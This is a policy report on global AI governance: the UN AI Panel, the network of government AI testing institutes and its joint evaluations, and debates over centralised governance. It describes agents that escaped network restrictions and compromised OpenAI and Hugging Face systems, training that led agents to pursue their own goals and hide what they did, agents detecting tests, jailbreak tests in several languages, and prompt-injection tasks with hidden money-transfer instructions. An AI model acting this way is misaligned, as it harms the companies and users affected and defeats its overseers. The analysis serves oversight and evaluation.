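The Panel may also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports, and has published two. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, posted in November 2026 by UNIN, a network of UN innovation staff, summarises the more recent one. The Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. It also recorded how countries had used test sets written with native speakers to check how well systems work locally. No other international body has covered these topics in the same way, and this work is a good use of a panel with members from 37 countries.

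The first brief, in September, was about a security incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was.

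Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had given far too much weight to the second lesson. They said the agents did what their developer had built them to do, and the Panel should have concentrated on the company's engineering and legal liability. They also objected to language that attributes motives to software, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the sake of the group.

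They are right that such language can distract readers from the company's responsibility. But a company can be negligent in how it contains an agent and also use a training method that produces an agent that looks for ways out. Liability law would give developers a reason to prevent both, but engineers would still need to know what caused the behaviour.

### Has the Panel shown that it is independent?

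Guterres introduced the Panel in July as "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues replied in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the Panel's members had not yet demonstrated this independence (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026). They stressed that they had no evidence of outside control, but objected that readers had to take the Panel's independence on trust.

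Money is one reason. The Panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology, but gave no amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of interests for the 40 members who wrote its report, although some of them work for companies whose products they assess. The critics disclosed that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the Panel and that the magazine has also received Omidyar money.

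Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments or UN officials could filter the findings. The Panel formally answered in its September press release that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that its secretariat does not direct the science. However, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates that secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office in charge, partly because UN bodies compete for AI mandates and donors.

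Another criticism is of how the report handles disagreement. The Panel's mandate is to record where scientists both agree and disagree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Ressa described it to journalists as the minimum on which everyone agreed. These descriptions cannot both be exactly right, and a reader cannot tell whether a particular sentence had 40 supporters or 25. The IPCC deals with this problem by attaching a level of confidence to each main finding. The Panel set out conflicting evidence on jobs and economic growth, but it was less open about the most important disputes, which are over catastrophic risk.

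Tucker and colleagues proposed five remedies:

1. publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements;
2. publish summaries of meetings and responses to outside comments;
3. present competing scientific views, with the strength of the evidence for each;
4. publish members' interests and full details of funding, with a standing committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict;
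5. pool donations and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The Panel would do better to publish its members' declarations of interest in a searchable database, as the European Medicines Agency does, than to follow the IPCC, whose authors disclose their interests confidentially to a committee. AI companies employ so many of the field's experts that members' interests should be public, and the Panel could publish them before its first full report in 2027. Summaries of its meetings, however, should leave out names, because some members live under governments that might punish them for an unwelcome remark.

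### Why the co-chairs will not recommend policy

Reporters at the July launch asked repeatedly why the Panel had made no recommendations. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary and said that people who had seen it had advised keeping the two separate. Ressa thought a report without recommendations would be usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The Global Dialogue is supposed to deal with policy.

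A journalist from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the problem without much success. This is a good argument against expecting too much from evidence, but a weaker one for making policy recommendations, because the IPCC does not make them either. Its reports set out what different choices would probably lead to, such as how fast emissions must fall to meet a given temperature limit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could do the same, for example by comparing what licensing, liability and voluntary testing have achieved in other industries. It made a start in September with its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, whose page lists methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

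The Panel has not strictly followed its own rule. It wrote in the preliminary report that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is hard to read as a neutral statement of fact. On 23 September, two days after the first brief came out, Bengio told the UN Security Council that he wanted frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

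Bengio had told reporters in July that he and Ressa took part in policy debates outside the Panel, and scientists do not give up their opinions when they join a committee. But a government that opposes licensing now has an easy excuse to dismiss the brief as advocacy. The co-chairs could reduce this problem by not campaigning during their term, although the Panel would lose some of the public attention that Bengio brings.

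Some campaigners think better evidence is not what is needed. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, wrote that the problem "was never a lack of evidence, but a lack of political will", and accused the Panel of refusing to name who profits from AI. The second charge is unfair, because the Panel named ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA as dominant suppliers and charted the revenues of leading AI companies, which together had reached an annual rate of about $73 billion. Salvaggio (2026), who also criticised the Panel in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, acknowledged that it had traced harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

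The first criticism is probably true of the United States and China, which have plenty of experts and disagree about much more than facts. It is less true of the 118 countries outside the main discussions, where many officials have had little information beyond what companies and larger governments tell them.

### Evidence that companies own

The Panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel relied on the same kind of evidence for its own claims about capabilities and did not explain how it had corrected for this.

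One of their examples, the doubling time for software tasks, is not the strongest because METR, rather than a developer, produced the measurements, although METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models. A better example is the Panel's statement that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure, and a company may have commercial reasons to exaggerate it. For the September brief, the Panel combined disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face with an investigation by METR, which gave readers at least one account from outside the companies.

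The IPCC depends less on companies for evidence than an AI panel would, since thousands of scientists outside the oil industry measure the climate. For AI, Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would collect test results, usage data and reports of harm from companies, remove confidential details and pass the rest to scientists. Reporting requirements could oblige companies to take part, and legal protection could encourage them to be frank.

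They thought AI safety institutes could do this job. The Panel would then rely less on the companies' own publications but more on the few governments whose institutes can examine the most advanced models.

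## The case for a network of government testing institutes

A government testing institute can run an AI model itself, whereas a scientific panel relies on what others publish about it. If a minister wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, she can ask the developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer, or officials who have the staff, computing power and permission to test it. Some tests require more access than customers get. In evaluations described in *AI Safety* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested agents with the provider's cybersecurity filters switched off to find out the most the agents could do.

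The main argument for linking these institutes is that they can share work and expertise. Testing methods are immature, and without a network each country would have to write its own tests and discover the same mistakes alone. Few institutes employ people who can judge a model's answers in Farsi, Kiswahili and Korean, but ten institutes together can cover all three languages.

### From the Seoul statement to ten members

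Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The United States, Japan and Singapore soon followed, and the EU created an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government announced that the group would align its work on "research, standards and testing" and launch a network of its institutes.

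The United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed. The ten members are still Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

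They usually meet alongside summits or research conferences. Britain coordinates the Network in 2026, which has mainly meant leading the work on shared guidance.

### The pilot: one model and three sets of scores

Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning that Meta had published its trained parameters for others to download and run. They used public question sets on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about Llama, so they could use some sets that were already too easy to separate good models from each other.

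Their scores differed, as they reported in the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) | How it prompted the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
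| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

(An F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes.)

The three teams shared code and read the transcripts together to explain the differences in their mathematics scores. They traced the differences to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write while working towards it. After the correction, the Singaporean and American scores were almost the same. The British team had given the model a different set of worked examples, and its score was still 1.6 points below the American one.

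The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. None of the three scores is wrong, but the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help. A regulator who saw only one of them could easily misjudge the model.

The American institute also ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

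### How a score moves by 20 points

To see how such choices add up, suppose an institute gives a model 100 questions. The model always solves 60, solves 20 about half the time and never solves the other 20. On six of the 60 it always solves, it writes "1,200" where the answer key has "1200".

| Setting | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt; the grader accepts only an exact match | 54 + 10 = 64 |
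| The grader also accepts "1,200" | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Three attempts; one success is enough | 60 + 17.5 = 77.5 |
| A new prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the model now always solves 8 of the 20 it never solved | 68 + 17.5 = 85.5 |

In the third row, the chance of failing a question with even odds three times in a row is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The model therefore solves seven-eighths of those 20 questions at least once, or 17.5 on average. Its score rises from 64 to 85.5 with no change to the model itself.

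Which score to use depends on the purpose. A score that allows three attempts is reasonable for estimating what a patient hacker, who needs to succeed only once, could achieve. A hospital that relies on the first answer should look at the score for one attempt.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the next exercise, published in February 2025. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. It used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results.

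Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages were mostly a little lower than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, surprisingly, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

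The institutes also had another AI model grade the answers and compared its grades with those of human reviewers. The grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. These disagreements matter because AI grading makes large tests affordable.

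Reviewers with local knowledge found other problems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there.

Britain led a separate part of the testing on cybersecurity, described in the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). British staff ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts that France supplied, with ten attempts at each. All the members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, so they had much less to reconcile than in the pilot.

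### Agents, fraud and hacking

In July 2025 the institutes published a test of AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, carried out with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Some were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. Others were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages, one of which contained a password.

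The better agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%, but not every failure was dangerous. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or, on some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly, and in English about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks broke down for technical reasons. An agent that used tools badly could therefore score as low as a dishonest one. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, and a few carried out a harmful request while warning against doing it in real life.

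Two AI graders did worse here than the single grader had done on conversations. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity part on two open models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes its own office's role. The testers gave the models 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 others, again with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The results differed from what the pilot might have suggested. Changing the prompts or removing individual tools made no significant difference. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

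On the harder challenges, one model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failures. When the testers doubled the allowance, the success rate barely changed, because the model had been using it up on unproductive approaches. Without this second test, they could easily have concluded that the allowance was too small.

They also found that on about half of the 79 other challenges, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For these tasks, averaging the attempts instead of counting any success can change the score as much as it did in the invented example.

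*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for later exercises by the whole Network and found none published by October 2026. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, did continue the work on leaks. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as registering a new employee, with no attacker involved.

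### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Few scientists would object to any of them. Evaluators should have a clear objective, report their methods so others can repeat the work, choose settings that suit the purpose, check the quality of the results, describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

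The Network's *Best Practice* (2026), which followed in July, is more useful because it deals with specific mistakes. An evaluator who adjusts a prompt until a model does well, and then reports its score on the same questions, will overstate its ability. The members therefore suggest adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the other 20% to 30%. They want evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on, keep full logs and compare an AI grader's judgements with human ones on a sample of answers. They also advise checking whether a model found the answers online or showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

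The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps someone do something they could not otherwise do. A government would need these methods for the most serious risks. The members reasonably chose to start with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, and they plan to cover agents next.

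The institutes have good reason to hurry. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which outside evaluators told its agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The Network's guidance refers evaluators to other documents for advice on isolating agents.

The members had also listed five open questions in February, and in July three institutes each published an answer to one of them, according to UK AISI. Singapore wrote about testing a whole product rather than only the model inside it. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible but withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break safeguards. France advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change, and to start with a cheap version of the test.

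The other two questions were how flexible report templates should be, and whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. The second question is more important because, without a risk model, a government may learn that an AI model scored 80% but not whether that score is a cause for concern.

### A return to science or a retreat from safety?

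The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, a change reported in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes. The UK government said the new name reflected the group's "evolving priorities", and linked better measurement to public trust and wider use of AI. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the change as one of mandate as well as name.

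Good evidence supports the kinder interpretation. The pilot's organisers wrote in 2024 that they were not trying to produce "novel or safety-oriented results". In February 2025 the members warned readers not to treat their results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The Network was therefore concerned with measurement from the start, and the new name describes its joint work more accurately than the old one.

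But the Network's publications since then give its critics an argument too. In July 2025 its members were jointly testing agents for fraud, leaks and hacking, whereas its main product of the following year was a guide to ordinary benchmarks. American aims have also changed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

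Accepting a blander name was probably worthwhile if it helped keep the United States in the testing network, which would be much weaker without the country that hosts most frontier developers. The forthcoming guidance on agents will be better evidence of the members' priorities than the name.

### What three members can do at home

| | UK AISI | CAISI (United States) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
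| How it gets access | Companies agree | Companies agree | Companies agree, or the Commission demands it under the AI Act |
| What happens if a company refuses | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | The Commission can fine the company |
| Early public money | £100 million in 2023, for the taskforce that became the institute | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Joint exercises in which it ran models | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

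Britain started with far more money than the United States and has become one of the most experienced testers in the Network, but it cannot make developers hand over their models. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, noted that the government already seemed to be moving away from compulsory testing. In the United States, CAISI's job is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. It too can test unreleased models only when their developers agree.

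The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers, the strongest of any member. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office has less practice in joint testing than Britain or Singapore, which ran models in all three joint exercises while the office ran them in only one. This is a good argument for the Network, because the EU can learn methods from Britain that Britain has no power to impose on companies.

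### Testing by permission

The most serious objection is that companies decide what most institutes see. A developer can offer a model late, limit the tests or decline altogether. Scale AI, which the American institute chose as an outside evaluator, promised developers that they could test a model once and share the results with the Network "if desired". An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's research on how scientists who rely on industry for resources feel this pressure even when nobody censors them.

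The joint exercises do little to answer this objection. They mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they show that institutes can align their methods but not that the Network can get a closer look at an unreleased system. Better evidence comes from outside these exercises. Hersey reported in 2024 that the American and British institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model with the company's cooperation.

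Companies have reasons to agree to testing. Testers may find security flaws before criminals do, and cooperation can help prevent stricter laws. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reported that by September 2026 important AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, though access alone does not guarantee useful results. Pressure for mandatory audits is also growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want them.

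Even a thorough test does not oblige anyone to act. If members found that a model could help an amateur attack a power grid, each government would decide separately what to do, and most could only ask the developer for changes. This limitation probably made the Network easier to set up, since no government had to give up control over its own companies. It also makes the Network useful only to governments willing to act on what it finds.

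China's absence also limits the network. Members can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but only after release, and they have no agreed method that Chinese testers would also accept.

New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) argued that government technical experts are too narrow a group, and called for parallel talks with civil society, academics and business. Companies and civil society groups attended the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. They can comment there, but the institutes still choose what to test.

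### What Kenya was able to do

Kenya is the only African country in the Network and the only poorer one. Adan and colleagues went through the reports of all three exercises to see who had done what. In the language test, Kenyan staff reviewed the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. They did more for the agent test, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading instructions. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

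There is no record of Canada running one either, so money is not the whole explanation. The reports may also leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Still, the division of work has a drawback. In the agent test, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili but had little control over the graders. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which is not a member of the network.

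Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This should be fairly easy to arrange for Kenya. Its institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. If the joint tests use open-weight models, the other members would only need to pay for Kenya's computing time and would not need any company's permission.

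## One coordinating body or many linked forums

Kenya works with the Network on model tests, supports the Hiroshima Process through the Friends Group and has a seat in the Global Dialogue. Yet its companies cannot file a Hiroshima report, and nobody is responsible for coordinating the three forums. Some experts want a central body to do this, while others think a decentralised system suits AI better because it can act faster and is harder to disrupt.

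*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Governments have put most trade rules under the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, but have spread environmental policy over hundreds of agreements. For AI, centralisation could mean an agency with inspectors, one framework agreement or just a regular meeting of all governments, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind.

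### The network argument

Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings with a co-author from the Centre for European Policy Studies, want a "network of networks". Governments that already agree could act at once and bring in others later. For limits on military AI, the first members would have to be the United States and China, because no broader agreement is possible without them. Kerry and colleagues expect some forums to fail, but the others would carry on. Overlapping forums would also serve as natural experiments.

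GPAI's merger with the OECD's programme is a fair example of how having separate forums limits the damage when one disappoints. The partnership had used money and experts' time, but the OECD's own work continued throughout. Governments would have found it much harder to wind up a single agency responsible for all of AI.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports the same view by citing Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage water and fisheries. She found that many overlapping decision-making centres, which she called a polycentric system, could protect a shared resource without one authority in charge. But in the cases that worked best, people could usually see how much their neighbours took and penalise those who took too much. Governments can't easily see what happens inside one another's AI laboratories, and most of the forums have no penalties.

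### How far the internet comparison goes

Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance with the internet. When a cable breaks, data travels by another route. No government or company runs the whole system, and a loose group of organisations agrees on the technical rules. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names. It began under US government supervision and is now accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet". Kerry and colleagues take this as evidence that an international system can organise itself and last.

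They also describe the limits of the comparison. Connecting computers is mostly a technical job, whereas AI raises a much broader set of policy questions, so governments need a larger role. The internet has also helped harmful information spread, and engineers had to add security and privacy after millions of people were already using it. Adding protections that late should worry anyone who wants to govern AI the same way, because a developer can update a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

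The comparison is also weak because AI forums can't replace one another as data routes can. Every data route delivers the same message, but if the Framework Convention never gets its five ratifications, GPAI cannot oblige a state to let people contest a decision about their housing benefit. Having several forums therefore protects the flow of information between governments better than it protects legal duties.

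The internet does have some central coordination. Two websites cannot share a domain name, so there has to be one authoritative list, which ICANN coordinates. AI governance has a few similar needs, such as an agreed definition of an incident, but it doesn't need one body to decide how schools should use chatbots.

Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of points it connects. Nine forums could have 36 links between them, but each link is useful only if somebody maintains it, and a small country may have only one official to follow all nine forums.

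### The nuclear agency that nobody built

In spring 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate that would deal with AI far more capable than people. Guterres soon supported the idea. Others suggested copying the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport. Less than a year later, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single institution had faded. They thought AI raised too many different problems, involved too many kinds of organisation and had become too entangled in rivalry between the major powers.

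Nuclear inspectors have particular materials to account for, but a general AI agency, responsible for everything from benefits software to missile guidance, would have no equivalent. OpenAI's founders had asked for a narrower agency that covered only the most capable systems, and its inspectors could at least count chips and large training runs. Cihon and colleagues had already suggested that a central body might cover only military uses or computing hardware. Ho and colleagues also wanted stronger institutions, but divided the work among four, including a commission on frontier AI and a separate governance agency.

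A single coordinating body makes more sense for some tasks than for others. If Singapore develops a good test for AI agents, every other country can copy it, so it helps to have several institutes trying different methods. But if ten governments inspect large training runs and an eleventh does not, a reckless developer can move to the eleventh. Inspection is therefore the task for which one body with common rules would be most useful, but it is also the task governments are least willing to hand over.

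Guterres's own advisers made a more modest proposal. He convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its 39 members published an interim report that December. They did not settle how closely AI institutions should be linked, but they assumed there would be several. In their final report, in 2024, they called for an independent scientific body and a policy dialogue. Governments endorsed both that year in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The compact led to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can carry out inspections.

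### The argument for UN leadership

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, made the case for the UN in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical matters, but argue that rules written by small clubs will reflect the interests of the countries and companies that already have the technology. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. In their view, only the UN can bring every government together with the companies that build AI and the people it affects.

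They propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes that governments would negotiate:

- a common way to evaluate frontier models;
- a declaration on reliable information and elections;
- wider access to computing power, data and skills;
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
- a mechanism to help different national rules work together;
- an options paper on how to coordinate the existing institutions.

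The last annex would compare a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory. A council might direct other bodies, while an observatory would only report on them. Camelli and de Mooij are therefore more certain that the UN should lead than of how much authority it should have.

They also claim that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments brought scattered efforts into a single agreement with annexes. But Klein and Patrick use climate policy as a model of a system without a single authority, since it also depends on the ozone treaty, development banks, groups of cities and private coalitions. Both descriptions are partly right, because governments have a central climate treaty and many other bodies around it. Climate policy is therefore better evidence for combining a centre with a network than for choosing between them.

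### What a centre gains and loses

Cihon and colleagues looked at how governments had organised trade, the environment and other subjects. They found advantages on both sides.

| Consideration | Which way it points | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Towards a centre, which can shape what other bodies do | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules |
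| Cost of taking part | Towards a centre, with fewer meetings to attend and reports to write | Overlapping environmental agreements strained governments' resources |
| Speed | Towards many forums, where small groups can agree sooner | 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947; talks among 125 parties that began in 1986 took 91 months |
| Risk of failure | Towards many forums, because they are unlikely to fail together | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s |
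| Ambition | Towards many forums, because a state can join some agreements and refuse others | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping (taking an issue to a friendlier body) | Either way | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property between three organisations; campaigners escaped a deadlock and won a landmine ban |
| Coordination | Either way | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

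The trade talks that began in 1986 are a weaker case because they also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of countries was not the only reason they took so long. The clearest warning about separate forums comes from the ozone treaty of 1987. It encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until almost three decades later. AI forums could make a similar mistake if one pressed companies to publish full test results while another was trying to keep secret any details that would help attackers.

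Keeping up with many forums is hardest for campaign groups and countries with few officials, which may have to choose which meetings to attend. A powerful company can send people to all of them. But a company that wants to influence a central body needs to lobby in only one place. Cihon and colleagues therefore thought that companies could capture either kind of system.

They concluded that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a bad one would be worse than fragmentation because it might block better efforts for years. They recommended that the OECD or the UN's board of agency heads regularly check for conflicts between the forums' rules, steps to coordinate them, and signs that forums were filling gaps on their own. The evidence could come from expert surveys and software that compares documents.

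By late 2026 the record on these tests was mixed. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk in conflicting ways. The OECD's definition of AI, however, has spread into binding law, and the OECD and GPAI combined their work without orders from a central body. The Network has filled part of the gap in testing methods. But no international forum has the power to investigate when one company's AI agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

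Maas has since written a 600-page book on the architecture of global AI governance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on the book, calls it striking that Maas never mentions an architect. The omission is understandable, because no government or organisation has the authority to design the whole system.

### Strengthening the forums that exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, took a position between the two camps. They called the existing forums a "weak regime complex", in which a few institutions build on each other's work but most operate separately. The G7, for example, drew on the OECD and GPAI for the Hiroshima Process. They did not see every gap between forums as a problem. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have little reason to coordinate with engineers writing a risk standard for businesses. But it is wasteful and confusing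 for several bodies to write competing sets of AI principles.

Roberts and colleagues identified two kinds of obstacle to cooperation. First, governments see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and no higher authority can make them keep a promise. Second, the international institutions that might build trust have problems such as outdated procedures and overlapping mandates. A new agency would face the same rivalries and add another mandate. The researchers therefore preferred to give existing institutions more capacity and better links with each other.

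All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Roberts and colleagues noted that fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency on the tools for applying it. Some of the rest may have lost interest, but others may have lacked staff. Paying for technical help would probably achieve more in countries that lack staff than another declaration would.

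Strengthening and linking existing forums is the easiest approach to start, since it needs no new treaty. But there is no international AI inspectorate to strengthen, and most of the forums exclude military systems. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of a regime complex fits commercial AI reasonably well but does not fit strategic AI, where opposing security alliances pursue incompatible goals. Better links between SC 42 and the OECD would not affect strategic AI programmes.

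### What researchers found when they counted

The largest study of these institutions is by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, who coded more than a hundred of them in 2025. Geith set out the approach in an earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, which mapped the institutions that appeared between 2015 and 2024 by their number, variety, connections and hierarchy. The 2025 study found that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division of labour, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026).

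The first result confirms that nobody is in charge. The second weakens the claim that a network is naturally inclusive, because a system with many forums is not very open if most of them are in Europe. The third counts against Klein and Patrick's expectation that different institutions would take on different jobs. Kerry and colleagues could reply that overlap is useful because one body can take over if another fails. A count of overlapping bodies cannot settle whether the overlap is useful or wasteful, because it doesn't show whether either body could do the other's work alone.

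Guey and colleagues then did their own scoring of 15 AI institutions and agreements, including China's new organisation. They rated how much each emphasised development, meaning wider access to AI for poorer countries. None of the eight Western-led ones made it a central goal, but six of the other seven did. Bodies that admit members based on shared values tended to concentrate on rights and safety. The institutions therefore divide the work to some extent, but more by political grouping than by task. A government that wants help with both testing models and obtaining computing power may have to join institutions from more than one group.

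These scores should be treated with some caution because Guey and colleagues chose cases to represent four blocs they had already identified, and they have not tested whether other researchers would score the documents the same way.

### The Global Dialogue, the nearest thing to a centre

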